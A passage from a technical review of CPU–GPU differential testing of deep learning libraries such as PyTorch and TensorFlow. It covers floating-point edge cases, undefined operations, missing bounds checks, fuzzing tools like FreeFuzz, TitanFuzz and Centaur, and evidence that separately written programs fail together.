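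Another fault once let PyTorch's CUDA kernels accept inputs of the wrong size. In *Pytorch is allowing incorrect matrix multiplication when using cuda*, a layer that expects three numbers per row received ten. The CPU stopped with an error, while the GPU ran the layer and returned a result. The user in *Possible bug?* had the same problem and noticed it only because the backward pass failed. A respondent there called it a known bug that had recently been fixed.

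Matrix multiplication is defined only when the matrices' sizes match, and the library enforces this rule on the CPU, so the missing check on the GPU was a defect. It would be particularly easy to miss in inference, which has no backward pass that could fail and reveal it.

### Infinity, NaN and zero

Float32 cannot hold numbers above about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Larger results become infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN. The order of addition can decide which of these a correct kernel returns. Take the numbers 3 × 10³⁸, 3 × 10³⁸, −3 × 10³⁸ and −3 × 10³⁸, whose exact sum is 0:

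- Adding from left to right overflows at the first step and gives infinity.
- Adding the first pair and the last pair separately gives infinity and minus infinity, whose sum is NaN.
- Pairing each positive number with a negative one gives 0.

Wen and colleagues found that convolution could return infinity on AMD's and Intel's chips where it returned NaN on NVIDIA's. All three calculations follow IEEE 754, and PyTorch allows this difference between devices and warns of it in its documentation. A simpler example needs only one device. PyTorch returns infinity for the length of the float32 vector (10²⁰, 10²⁰) because the squares overflow, although the length itself, about 1.41 × 10²⁰, fits in float32.

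In a case from Red Hat's *BatchNorm1d exhibits NaN outputs on GPU due to extreme input values*, batch normalisation of two rows of numbers between −10³⁰ and 10³⁰ gave zeros on the CPU and NaN on the GPU, an NVIDIA A800. Both answers are wrong. With only two rows, each value lies exactly one standard deviation from the mean, so the layer should return −1 for the first row and 1 for the second.

The CPU returns zeros because the squared distances from the mean overflow, which makes the variance infinite, and a finite number divided by infinity is 0. The GPU may have computed the variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which would be infinity minus infinity and give NaN.

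The layer was also in training mode, because the script never called `eval()`. In evaluation mode, a new layer uses a stored mean of 0 and variance of 1, so it would return these inputs almost unchanged. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence about inference. Red Hat lists the report as unresolved, and PyTorch's documented terms don't require its developers to make the two devices agree here.

Some differences in exceptional values are defects, however. On Apple's chip, Wen and colleagues saw `reshape` turn NaNs into zeros, although the operator should only rearrange numbers. On AMD's chip, batch normalisation appeared to replace NaNs with values interpolated from nearby data, although its formula gives NaN for a NaN input. Both faults hide an earlier error in the model, because a developer who sees an ordinary number in the output has no reason to look for a NaN in the middle.

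### Problems that magnify rounding

Linear algebra has inputs for which even a finite answer is unreliable. Consider these two equations, with ε = 0.0000001:

x + y = 2

x + (1 + ε)y = 2 + ε

The solution is x = 1 and y = 1. But in float32, 2 + ε rounds to 2, while 1 + ε stays above 1, because neighbouring numbers just above 2 are twice as far apart as those just above 1. With the right-hand side of the second equation rounded to 2, the solution becomes x = 2 and y = 0.

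PyTorch's documentation warns that its solvers may silently return incorrect results for ill-conditioned matrices, and that the results may vary between devices. Its decompositions can also go wrong when two of a matrix's singular values are close together. In these cases, the CPU and GPU are allowed to return completely different answers. Before reporting a difference, a tester can compute the matrix's condition number with `torch.linalg.cond`, which measures how strongly the matrix magnifies small errors. Running the calculation in float64 often helps but does not solve every case.

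### Results that depend on which write comes last

Some operators allow more than one result for the same input, and parallel hardware may produce a different one each time. *Max pooling* keeps the largest value in each window of an image and can also record its position. `max_unpool2d` reverses this by writing the values back to their recorded positions. If 5 and 7 both have to be written to position 2, the result depends on which one the device writes last.

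Wen and colleagues ran this operator 10,000 times with repeated positions. NVIDIA's chip gave the same output every time, and AMD's gave three different outputs. The operation doesn't define which value to keep when positions repeat, so AMD's kernel is not defective and NVIDIA's repeatable result is no more correct. Random positions between 0 and 4 often repeat, but max pooling with non-overlapping windows never records the same position twice.

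Testers face a similar choice with sorting. PyTorch's tests for Apple GPUs list known mismatches with the CPU, including one for sorting arrays with duplicate elements. The sorted values match, but the reported positions of equal elements differ. The mismatch disappears with a *stable* sort, which keeps equal elements in their original order. A tester can use a stable sort on both devices or compare only the values.

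The same list contains a power, 9⁸, which came out as 43,046,716 on Apple's GPU instead of 43,046,721. The calculation used float32, which can represent only multiples of 4 at that size. The closest possible answer was therefore 43,046,720, and Apple's result was the next float32 number below it. This is an ordinary deviation, since IEEE 754 doesn't require correct rounding for powers. If the calculation had used integers, the exact answer would have been available and an error of 5 would have been a defect. Apple changed the result in macOS 13.

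### Undefined operations

C and C++, the languages behind most kernels, do not define the result of dividing a whole number by zero or of converting infinity to a whole number. Wen and colleagues show how far the answers can differ:

| Operation | NVIDIA | AMD | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 ÷ 0 in whole numbers | 4,294,967,295 | 8 | 0 |
| Infinity to a 64-bit integer | 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 | −4,294,967,296 | not reported |

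AMD's chip returned the original number plus one, which is why the result was 8. The specification doesn't define the result in any of these cases, so reporting that one device is wrong would be a false alarm. The model still has a problem, because its output depends on a meaningless number. The tester should look for the step that produced the zero or the infinity. The cause is often a mistake in the model or an unrealistic test input.

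### Positions outside the array

A language model looks up each token in a table with one row per token. If the table has four rows, numbered 0 to 3, a request for row 4 is *out of bounds*. A program that doesn't check for this reads whatever is next in memory.

The H200 and Intel's chip stopped with a clear error on out-of-bounds memory accesses. AMD's chip reported about 1,700 fewer of these errors, and many models that failed on the H200 ran on AMD's chip and returned plausible numbers. When AMD's chip did stop, it often gave only a general "memory access violation" message that did not identify the operator.

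The returned number is neither right nor wrong, because the input was invalid. The missing check is still a defect that matters for security. If an attacker can choose the position, an unchecked read may reveal other data in the GPU's memory, and an unchecked write may change it. Wen and colleagues describe AMD's missing checks as a potential vulnerability, but they did not build an attack.

These cases do not count towards AMD's disagreement rate of 0.2% (about 180 models), which covers only models that ran on every device. An error on only one side is also a disagreement, so including the roughly 1,700 models with missing errors would make AMD's number about ten times larger.

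### Faults in the code around a kernel

Devices can disagree even when their kernels are correct. In *A small MPS debugging story*, a PyTorch developer had changed the slicing code, which all devices share, to call an internal function directly instead of through the dispatcher. MPS, PyTorch's Apple GPU backend, has its own version of that function, which sets up information its kernels need later. The direct call skipped this setup, so the problem appeared only on Apple's GPU. Restoring the call through the dispatcher fixed it, and the developer planned an automatic check for similar calls.

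Views also cause trouble because their consecutive elements may not be adjacent in memory. Suppose memory holds the matrix with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. The transposed matrix uses the same memory but reads it in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. Such a tensor is *non-contiguous*, and a kernel that writes its results to it one after another in memory would put some of them in the wrong places.

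Some operators on Apple's and Huawei's chips raise an error on non-contiguous tensors, a limitation users can work around by copying the tensor first. A kernel that accepts the tensor but returns wrong numbers has a defect. PyTorch fixed this problem in its random-number operators on Apple GPUs by writing the results to a contiguous block of memory and then copying them into place.

Users can take a long time to suspect the library in such cases. When the loss, the measure of a network's error, stopped falling, elanapearl (2025) spent days changing training settings. The cause was a bug in PyTorch, and finding it meant studying memory layouts and kernels.

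### One device, with and without a compiler

Wen and colleagues also ran the 77,291 models whose results agreed on every device through PyTorch's two compilers, the older JIT and the newer TorchDynamo, and compared the results with uncompiled runs on the same device. On NVIDIA's and AMD's chips, the few differences were mostly between infinity and NaN, which a compiler can cause without a defect by reordering a calculation. On Apple's and Huawei's chips, about 1.1% of the models differed, mostly by large amounts, which suggests errors in the chip makers' compilers.

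Some models never finished compiling. One step of the JIT compiler simplifies conditions in the program, and a later step sometimes undid the change, so the two steps repeated forever. This happened to nine models on the H200, nine on AMD's chip, twelve on Huawei's, seven on Apple's and three on Intel's. This compiler code is part of PyTorch and isn't specific to any device, so a model may hang on both devices being compared.

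### An operator that never ran on the GPU

If a device has no kernel for an operator, the run should stop with an error. A user in *A guide to using your M-Series Mac GPU with PyTorch* got this error for the cumulative sum, which computes the running totals of a list. The message included a suggestion to set the environment variable `PYTORCH_ENABLE_MPS_FALLBACK=1`, which sends unsupported operators to the CPU.

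A library is allowed to send the work to the CPU, since the user still gets a correct answer, only more slowly. In a CPU–GPU test, however, this means comparing the CPU with itself, and an environment variable set months earlier for another project can cause it unnoticed. A tester should clear the variable before the run and treat the resulting error as a missing operator.

Clearing the variable is not always enough, because some operators fall back silently. In the study by Wen and colleagues, a model that fell back to the CPU on the Apple machine was still compared with the H200, so for those operators the study unintentionally compared a CPU with a GPU. Those results don't measure Apple's GPU, and the 47 unsupported operators detected there are probably an undercount.

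## Whole models, single operators and generated programs as test inputs

Comparing CPU and GPU results can expose a fault only if the test runs the faulty kernel on an input that triggers it. Wen and colleagues reached more kernels by cutting real models into pieces and rejoining them. Other researchers have used test inputs ranging from complete trained networks to single calls with one changed argument, and have found different bugs with each kind.

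Many of their tools are *fuzzers*, programs that automatically generate large numbers of inputs and check for failures. They usually look for crashes, which requires only one device, and for results that differ between devices. The headline totals in their papers combine both kinds of failure and sometimes include others.

### What pre-trained models reach

A pre-trained model runs its operators with the shapes, settings and values of real use, so users could encounter the bugs it exposes. But it covers few operators. *Free Lunch for Testing*, which introduced the fuzzer FreeFuzz, counts 59 TensorFlow functions in CRADLE's 30 models. (Fuzzing papers count the functions that a Python programmer can call, and several functions may use the same operator.) FreeFuzz's developers also ran 102 PyTorch models and recorded 10,898 different calls, but to only 145 functions. The much shorter code examples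 in PyTorch's documentation made 1,259 different calls to 427 functions.

Later layers can also hide an error. Suppose a convolution correctly returns 0.3 and 0.9 for two neighbouring pixels on the CPU, but a faulty GPU kernel returns 0.6 and 0.9. If the next layer is max pooling and both pixels fall in one window, the pooling layer returns 0.9 on both devices and the model's outputs match. Comparing every layer's output avoids this but raises the risk of false alarms.

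When a model exposes a difference, the tester has to find the library call that caused it. The 49 PyTorch models that Xie and colleagues collected for SORT each make 339 library calls on average, and the largest makes 1,143.

### Altered and generated models

LEMON and Audee, both from 2020, start from existing models and change them automatically to reach more of the library. LEMON can alter a layer internally, or add or delete whole layers. A new layer has to return an array of the same shape as its input so that the output fits the next layer. LEMON can therefore insert a ReLU almost anywhere, but not a convolution that halves the width of the image.

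The shape rule leaves LEMON little to add to a model. When FreeFuzz's developers reran LEMON, its 12 starting models called 30 TensorFlow functions and the altered models called 35. The number of different calls rose from 1,808 to 7,916, but the number of lines of C and C++ code executed rose by less than 1%, and the run took 25 hours. These figures come from the paper on FreeFuzz, a competing tool, but the shape rule alone would explain most of them.

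Muffin (2022) builds models from scratch and tests training as well as inference. People must first specify the input and output shapes each function allows, and Muffin inserts reshaping steps where the shapes of two layers don't match. It covered 79 of more than 3,300 TensorFlow functions.

All three tools follow CRADLE in comparing library backends, so their bug counts are not direct evidence about CPU and GPU kernels. A tester could still run the tools' generated models on both a CPU and a GPU. LEMON and CRADLE could have found only one of the 49 bugs that FreeFuzz found, which suggests that whole models and single calls expose largely different faults.

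### Single operators taken from existing code

FreeFuzz tests one function at a time. It gets its inputs in four steps:

1. It collects code that already calls the library, from the documentation, the library's own tests and about 100 public models for each library.
2. It runs this code and records the type, shape and value of every argument.
3. It changes some of the recorded arguments. It may switch a tensor from float32 to float16, pick random values, or borrow a value that a similar function received for an argument of the same name.
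4. It runs each new call on the CPU, on the GPU with cuDNN and on the GPU without cuDNN, and compares the results.

The collected code covered 470 PyTorch and 688 TensorFlow functions. Generating and running 1,000 variants for each function took 7.3 hours for PyTorch and 9.9 hours for TensorFlow.

Testing a single operator call avoids two difficulties of testing whole models. Both devices receive exactly the same input, so earlier layers cannot introduce deviations, and the tester already knows which function to inspect.

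Borrowing argument values from one operator for another tests settings that ordinary models rarely use. FreeFuzz took the padding mode "reflect", which mirrors the image at its edges, from a call to PyTorch's two-dimensional convolution and passed it to the three-dimensional convolution. The program crashed, although the documentation for the three-dimensional convolution also allows that value.

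The third mode exposed a fault that an ordinary CPU–GPU test would have missed. The outputs of a convolution with 1×1 filters summed to −523.53 with cuDNN and −601.62 without it. The CPU result agreed with the cuDNN result, so only the GPU run without cuDNN was wrong. PyTorch uses cuDNN by default for most convolutions, so an ordinary test would have compared the two runs that agreed. The faulty kernel would have gone unnoticed until a user's input or settings made PyTorch use it.

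Another bug came from an invalid input. FreeFuzz gave the unpooling operator `MaxUnpool2d` random positions between −32,768 and 32,767. The CPU run stopped with an error, while the GPU run returned a wrong result without raising one. The developers gave the missing GPU check high priority.

FreeFuzz also runs a check on a single device, based on the rule that a 16-bit calculation should take less time than the same one in 32 bits. For one transposed convolution on an A100, the 16-bit version took 0.377 seconds and the 32-bit version took 0.101 seconds. PyTorch's developers confirmed this as a performance bug.

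### Programs written by language models

Some faults appear only when a program makes several calls in a row. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Fuzzers* (Deng, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes TitanFuzz, which uses language models to write short test programs. TitanFuzz gives Codex, a model trained on public code, a function's name and arguments, with instructions to import the library, create input data and call the function. It then blanks out parts of the resulting programs, and a smaller model, InCoder, fills them in to make variants.

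TitanFuzz scores programs higher for long chains of dependent calls and many different functions, and lower for repeated calls with the same inputs. It runs each program on the CPU and the GPU and compares all the variables, including intermediate ones. It covered 1,329 PyTorch functions and 2,215 TensorFlow functions.

One of its programs took the logarithm of a random matrix that included negative numbers, which gives NaN, and passed the result to the matrix exponential. The output should also have contained NaN, but it did so only on the CPU, not on the GPU. Passing the same matrix of NaNs directly to the matrix exponential did not trigger the fault, which came from a synchronisation error between the two calls. Saving an intermediate result and rerunning one operator on it, the usual way to isolate a fault, would therefore have missed this one.

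Another program exposed a difference that no tolerance can catch. Floating-point numbers include both 0 and −0, which count as equal. PyTorch's `clamp`, which forces numbers into a given range, left −0 unchanged on the CPU but returned 0 on the GPU. The deviation is |−0 − 0| = 0, so the results match, but the program then divided 1 by them and got minus infinity on the CPU and infinity on the GPU. The developers confirmed this as a bug, although −0 arguably already lies in the range from 0 to 1.

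Developers also confirmed a high-priority bug in which PyTorch's histogram function counted NaNs in its first bin on the CPU. A tester who assumed the CPU result was correct would have wrongly attributed the bug to the GPU.

Language models tend to write typical code, which is less likely to expose new bugs because many users have already run code like it. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers*, therefore showed the models past failures. Their tool, FuzzGPT, collected 1,750 programs from PyTorch's bug reports and fixes and 633 from TensorFlow's. By default, it shows the model six of these programs and asks it to describe a possible bug in a new function, then write code that would trigger it.

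The model predicted that TensorFlow's copy of a NumPy array might share memory with the original. The test program copied the numbers 0 to 9 and then changed the original's 3 to 42. On the CPU the copy changed too, but on the GPU it kept its 3. Comparing the CPU and GPU copies before that change would have shown no difference. The developers treated this as a security vulnerability because a program could silently alter data that another part of its code had supposedly copied.

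FuzzGPT also compares gradients computed in different ways, which can find faults on a single device but mostly matters for training. Its unusual programs fail more often. Only 27% of the unique PyTorch programs that its default version generated ran without an error and called the intended function.

### Common chains from real models

PyTorch's developers noted that several of TitanFuzz's crash reports did not look like problems real users would have, including a crash caused by calling the same configuration function twice. Xie and colleagues built SORT to test combinations of operators that real models use.

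SORT turns each of its 49 models into a graph of calls and searches for chains that occur at least five times, such as convolution followed by batch normalisation and ReLU. It found 728 chains of two to seven calls, which use only 15 different functions in total.

All of SORT's inputs were valid because it copies the shapes, types and value ranges of real runs. For the same 15 functions, only 42% of TitanFuzz's inputs were valid. In FreeFuzz's runs that checked output values, 7% were valid, and for convolution only about one in 2,000. An invalid input usually stops both devices before any kernel runs, so there are no results to compare, but it can reveal a missing check, as happened with `MaxUnpool2d`.

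Chaining calls makes it harder to see where a deviation starts, because from the second call onwards the two devices receive slightly different inputs. SORT attributes 796 of its 3,376 "precision bugs" to addition, but under IEEE 754 identical inputs give identical sums on both devices, so those deviations must have started earlier in the chain.

Xie and colleagues' control experiment supports this. When they tested the 15 functions one at a time, only convolution, batch normalisation and the linear layer exceeded the limit. In the chains, twelve functions were involved in disagreements, including `flatten`, which only rearranges numbers. CRADLE's measure of how much a deviation grows within each layer would separate the layers that add to a deviation from those that only pass it on.

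### Learned rules for valid inputs

Another way to get valid inputs is to work out the rules for a function's inputs. Some rules are simple but hard to find. PyTorch can add two tensors if their sizes match when read from the right, where a size of 1 or a missing size matches anything. Tensors of shapes (5, 3, 4, 1) and (3, 1, 1) can be added, but tensors of shapes (3, 4) and (2, 4) can't. The documentation of `torch.add` only mentions this rule by name, with the definition on a different page.

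Naziri, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning*, built Centaur to learn such rules. It uses a language model to propose rules in a fixed formal notation from a function's documentation and error messages. Centaur rejects any rule that a known valid input breaks, then drops rules that do not affect the share of valid inputs. For five functions, it threw out 119 of 141 rules, and a manual check confirmed all of those decisions.

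A constraint solver then finds combinations of shapes, number formats and value ranges that satisfy the remaining rules, and Centaur fills them with random values. About 98% of its PyTorch inputs were valid, compared with 43% for TitanFuzz on the functions that both tools support.

Centaur reports both crashes and differences between CPU and GPU results. One crash came from asking PyTorch to shuffle two channels in three groups. The cause may be a later division by 2 ÷ 3, which is 0 in integer arithmetic. A tester needs only one device to find this crash.

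A difference between devices turned up in TensorFlow's local response normalisation, which scales each value x down when the values around it are large:

y = x / (1 + α · S)^β

Here S is the sum of the squares of the values in the window, including x. Centaur generated a test with α = 10, β = −1 and a window containing only x. The negative exponent turns the division into a multiplication, so y = x · (1 + 10x²). For an x of about 0.96, the CPU returned 9.86. The GPU raised an error because cuDNN requires β to be at least 0.01.

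Naziri and colleagues blamed TensorFlow rather than cuDNN, since PyTorch also uses cuDNN and gave matching results on both devices. This is weak evidence, because PyTorch builds this function from average pooling and a power, without cuDNN's normalisation routine. PyTorch also averages the squares over the window instead of adding them up, which is why its answer was 2.74. Still, TensorFlow accepts a setting on one device and rejects it on the other, and this difference does not depend on rounding or tolerance.

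A large difference between CPU and GPU results does not necessarily indicate a fault. Centaur found a PyTorch function whose CPU and GPU results differed by about 1.07 billion, but the developers rejected the report, attributing the difference to floating-point arithmetic in LAPACK and cuSOLVER, the linear algebra libraries behind the two kernels. Naziri and colleagues maintain that it was not a false positive. PyTorch's documentation allows even a difference of that size if the input was ill-conditioned; otherwise, the developers dismissed a real fault.

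### Bug patterns moved to similar functions

All these tools depend on a general check. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents TransFuzz, which gives each test its own check. TransFuzz starts from 7,466 old PyTorch bug reports. From each report, a language model extracts the function, the conditions that triggered the bug and the way to recognise it. TransFuzz then searches for functions with a similar purpose and has a model write a test for the same mistake in them.

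PyTorch has a function that checks whether an NVIDIA GPU supports the bfloat16 format. On machines without such a GPU, it once raised an error instead of returning false. TransFuzz generated a similar test for the Intel GPU version of the function and found a bug there too. Comparing CPU and GPU results doesn't apply here, because the function only reports what the machine supports.

A transferred check may not make sense for the new function. One old bug made a × b differ from b × a in compiled code. TransFuzz applied the same check, that order doesn't affect the result, to `fmod`, which computes the remainder of a division. Order matters there, because the remainder of 5 ÷ 3 is 2 and that of 3 ÷ 5 is 3. TransFuzz catches many such mistakes, including this one, by asking a language model further questions.

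Even so, 28.58% of the silent bugs that TransFuzz flagged were false alarms. In one case, compiled and uncompiled attention code produced different gradients. The report passed every automatic check, and PyTorch's developers at first gave it high priority. After several rounds of discussion, they decided that the compiler's optimisations had caused an acceptable numerical difference. The 28.58% rate covers all the checks for silent bugs, so the rate for CPU–GPU disagreements alone may differ.

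TransFuzz found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, and CPU–GPU comparison could have caught only one of them, in the sparse version of `log_softmax`. But not all 31 were wrong inference results, so this ratio doesn't measure how often the comparison misses wrong results. Seven of the others were misleading messages, and several concerned random seeds, gradients or saving a model. Four bugs are in the "wrong outputs" category, and two of those are in functions that only report which features are available.

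### How many bugs the comparison itself found

The papers count in different ways, so the table says which bugs each split covers.

| Tool | Total reported | Found by crash | Found by CPU–GPU comparison | Confirmed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeFuzz | 49 | not separated | not separated | 38 | not given |
| TitanFuzz | 65 | 19 of the 53 confirmed | 34 of the 53 confirmed | 53 | 8 |
| FuzzGPT | 76 | 25 of the 49 confirmed as new | at most 24 of those 49 | 61 | 9 |
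| SORT | 18 | 0 | 18 | not given | not given |
| Centaur | 26 | 7 | 19 | 18 | 4 |
| TransFuzz | 79 | 48 | 1 | not given | not given |

The comparison accounts for 64% of TitanFuzz's confirmed bugs and 73% of Centaur's reports. FuzzGPT's share is lower than the upper limit in the table because some of its inconsistencies concern gradients. Of its 49 new bugs, 30 concern gradients and 24 are inconsistencies, so at least five must be both. That leaves at most 19 inconsistencies that could matter for inference.

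TransFuzz found only one CPU–GPU case, but Centaur, also from 2026, reported 12 PyTorch bugs and 7 TensorFlow bugs from CPU–GPU differences. Zhang and colleagues also ran FreeFuzz and TitanFuzz on PyTorch 2.6, and each found one CPU–GPU bug and no crashes. But they built that test around functions in which TransFuzz had already found bugs, most of them of other kinds, so the low counts don't show that the comparison has run out of bugs to find.

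Few of the wrong results were precision errors. Xie and colleagues reviewed 143 PyTorch issues from five earlier tools, including FreeFuzz and TitanFuzz, and found only four precision errors, three of them from TitanFuzz. TitanFuzz had 31 confirmed PyTorch bugs. Even if all 19 of its crashes were in PyTorch, at least 12 of the 31 were wrong results, so most of its wrong results were not small numerical errors. Its developers' examples involve missing NaNs, infinities with the wrong sign and miscounted values. Choosing a tolerance of 0.001 or 0.0001 makes little difference to detecting bugs like these.

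Developers rejected 12% of the reports from TitanFuzz and FuzzGPT and 15% of Centaur's. The false alarm rate of the raw comparison is probably higher because, for example, Naziri and colleagues reviewed Centaur's logged differences by hand and reported only those they judged real. Zhang and colleagues write that TitanFuzz produces many false positives, often because a program uses random numbers and would give different results even if it ran twice on one device.

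A rejected bug report does not always mean that the code was right. Developers who declined to fix bugs reported by FuzzGPT usually cited precision or efficiency, which may mean that they accepted a known inaccuracy. TitanFuzz found that shifting a number's binary digits to the right by a negative number of places gave different results on the CPU and the GPU. Developers rejected this report, explaining that the two devices use different shift operations and that the result depends on the implementation. The documentation did not mention this, and TitanFuzz could not have inferred it from the two outputs.

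## Which side is wrong, and errors both sides share

If the CPU returns 3 and the GPU returns 5, the two numbers don't show which device is wrong, or whether both are. To decide, a tester needs other evidence, such as the operator's documentation, a more precise calculation or another implementation.

### The written specification

The documentation shows most clearly which side is wrong when an operator only moves or compares numbers, because these operations involve no rounding. For example, a Toeplitz matrix repeats one value along each diagonal, so a function that builds one only copies its inputs. Duan and colleagues gave JAX's Toeplitz function the first column (NaN, ∞, −0) and the first row (NaN, 2, 3). The correct matrix has NaN only on its main diagonal, but JAX returned NaN in all nine places. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

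Sometimes neither device is wrong, because the input violates the operator's documented conditions. TensorFlow has an operator that computes gradients for local response normalisation and takes the layer's earlier output as one of its inputs. Its CPU and GPU results differed when a program passed in other numbers instead. According to *Differential Testing of Cross Deep Learning Framework APIs* (Deng, Meng and colleagues, 2023), TensorFlow's developers considered this reasonable, because the operator's result is meaningful only if that input is the layer's output.

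### A more precise run

For operators that round, the tester can repeat the calculation in float64 and see whether the CPU or GPU float32 result is closer to the float64 result. Converting the input from float32 to float64 is exact, so the float64 run uses the same input values.

Rerunning a computation in float64 can show which side is wrong, as with the hyperbolic sine, sinh(x). Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Tensor-Algebraic Property Skeletons* that the deep learning compiler TVM computes it as (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2, which loses digits near zero. For x = 0.0001, float32 rounds eˣ to 1.00010002 and e⁻ˣ to 0.99989998, and half their difference is 0.00010001659. The same formula in float64 gives 0.00010000000. If a GPU returned 0.00010001659 and a CPU returned 0.0001, the float64 result would indicate that the GPU was wrong, with a relative error nearly 3,000 times that of a single float32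 rounding.

The side identified as less accurate may still have no defect. Qiu and colleagues counted 62 alarms of this kind in TVM separately from its faults, because the formulas were mathematically correct.

The float64 run can also contain the same mistake as the float32 run. Programmers often write a kernel once and compile it for both formats, so a misplaced constant would appear in both. The CPU's float64 result would then agree with its faulty float32 result, and the GPU would wrongly appear to be at fault.

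The tester can check one suspicious number without using the library's kernels. Every finite float32 number is a whole number times a power of two, so Python's `fractions` module can add up the 147 products behind one convolution output exactly. This is far too slow for a whole layer, but one element is often enough to decide which side is wrong.

### A third implementation, and a vote

Duan and colleagues used NumPy and SciPy, another numerical library for Python, as references where they could. In one case, they tested the inverse error function, which grows without limit as its input approaches 1. For the largest float32 number below 1, TensorFlow returned infinity, while the reference returned 3.8325071. A plausible cause is a step that adds 1 to the input. In float32 that sum rounds to 2, the same result as for an input of 1, where infinity is correct.

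With three or more results, a tester could take a majority vote, but Duan and colleagues did not treat the majority as proof. A vote helps only if the implementations are independent. In their study, Keras ran on top of TensorFlow, so one faulty TensorFlow kernel could produce the same wrong result in both. NumPy and PyTorch's CPU kernels may also both use Intel's MKL for matrix multiplication, depending on how each was built. If they do, their agreement adds no evidence that the multiplication is correct.

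The third implementation must also use the routine in question, which PyTorch did not when Centaur's developers relied on it to clear cuDNN.

### When to trust the CPU

Many testers treat the CPU result as the reference. This is reasonable for input checks, which were missing on the GPU in several of the earlier cases. A float64 result from the CPU is also a good reference when the problem is well conditioned and the tester has checked the formula against the documentation.

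When the CPU and GPU float32 results differ by a plausible rounding error, either may be the more accurate. CPU kernels can also have larger faults. Duan and colleagues ran their tests on CPUs whenever possible, and the libraries' developers have fixed 23 of the problems the team reported. Wen and colleagues used a GPU, NVIDIA's H200, as the reference, which carries the same risk.

### The same wrong answer on both devices

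All these methods start from a disagreement. If both devices return the same wrong answer, the tester has no reason to look further.

CPU and GPU runs share the code above the kernels. If a shared shape check wrongly rejects a valid input, both runs stop with the same error. If a shared type rule keeps a sum in unsigned 8-bit integers where the documentation specifies 64 bits, 250 + 10 becomes 4 on both devices. Many operators also have no kernels of their own and call other operators instead, so a mistake in how those calls are combined affects both devices.

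A hypothetical operator called `normalise_rows` should divide each number by the sum of its row. Its author builds it from a sum and a division but adds up the columns by mistake. For a matrix with rows (1, 3) and (2, 2), the correct output has rows (0.25, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.5). The faulty operator divides by the column sums, 3 and 5, and returns (0.33, 0.60) and (0.67, 0.40). The CPU and GPU both add and divide correctly, so their outputs match and the test passes.

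Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Differential Testing With LLMs For Testing Deep Learning Libraries*, argue that shared code often prevents comparisons within one library from revealing bugs. They found an example in TensorFlow's `is_non_decreasing`, which checks whether a list never goes down. The function subtracted each number from the next and tested whether every difference was at least zero. For the unsigned 32-bit integers (10, 9), 9 − 10 wraps around to 4,294,967,295, so the function returned "true". Unsigned differences are never negative, so it could never return "false" for an unsigned list. The CPU and GPU gave the same wrong answer, although their subtraction kernels handled unsigned arithmetic correctly. TensorFlow's developers fixed the function by comparing neighbouring numbers directly.

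Duan and colleagues measured how often the CPU and GPU share an error, using bugs they had found by comparing libraries. They replayed 60 of their cases, 50 of which could run on both devices. The CPU and GPU agreed in all 50.

This doesn't show that CPU–GPU comparison misses nearly all faults, because the 50 cases came from a search that compared libraries on CPUs, which favours faults that don't depend on the device. Developers had confirmed only 25 of the study's 72 reports, so some of the 50 may be deliberate differences between libraries, on which the CPU and GPU should agree. Each replay also used a single fixed input. When Duan and colleagues ran FreeFuzz, which compares CPU and GPU results on its own inputs, it rediscovered 2 of the 15 defects it could have found.

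### Programs written separately can fail together

The CPU and GPU kernels usually come from different developers, but their mistakes may still be correlated, so both kernels may fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. At the time, some engineers proposed running several such versions of a critical program and taking the majority's answer. Some also proposed testing two versions against each other and treating their output as correct whenever they agreed.

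Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a 28th, heavily tested program.

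Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Version 20, from California, failed on all 323 tests that version 8, from Virginia, failed. If the two had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been 0.3 tests.

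About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but the cosine barely changes for angles near zero. A program that ignores differences below 0.00001 can tell angles of 0.001 and 0.002 radians apart, but it treats their cosines, 0.9999995 and 0.9999980, as equal. Knight and Leveson attributed this error to a poor understanding of numerical analysis, not to the specification.

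Supporters of the multi-version approach criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* objected that some of them had described it inaccurately. In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 69 programs written by AI coding agents from five vendors. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) compares the results. The table gives the number of tests, out of a million, on which at least two programs failed.

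| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

These figures overstate the danger for a CPU–GPU test because they include tests on which both programs failed but gave different wrong answers, which a comparison would catch. The launch program's results were all yes-or-no values, which can easily match by chance. To escape detection, two faulty convolution kernels would have to return nearly the same wrong numbers, which is likely only if they contain the same mistake. But kernel developers work from the same formulas and textbooks, and they may make the same mistakes in corner cases such as empty arrays or ties. Agreement between two kernels is therefore limited evidence that both are correct, and multiplying their failure rates is not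 a reliable way to estimate how often both are wrong.

### Counterparts in other libraries

One remedy is to compare an operator with its *counterpart*, a function in another library that should do the same thing. Finding counterparts and translating the inputs is difficult.

TensorScope, by Deng, Meng and colleagues, takes its counterparts from model converters. A converter must already contain rules for replacing each operator of one library with operators of another, including the order of the arguments. From eight converters, TensorScope collected counterparts covering 1,658 functions in six libraries. It reported 257 bugs, including 177 crashes and 80 inconsistent results.

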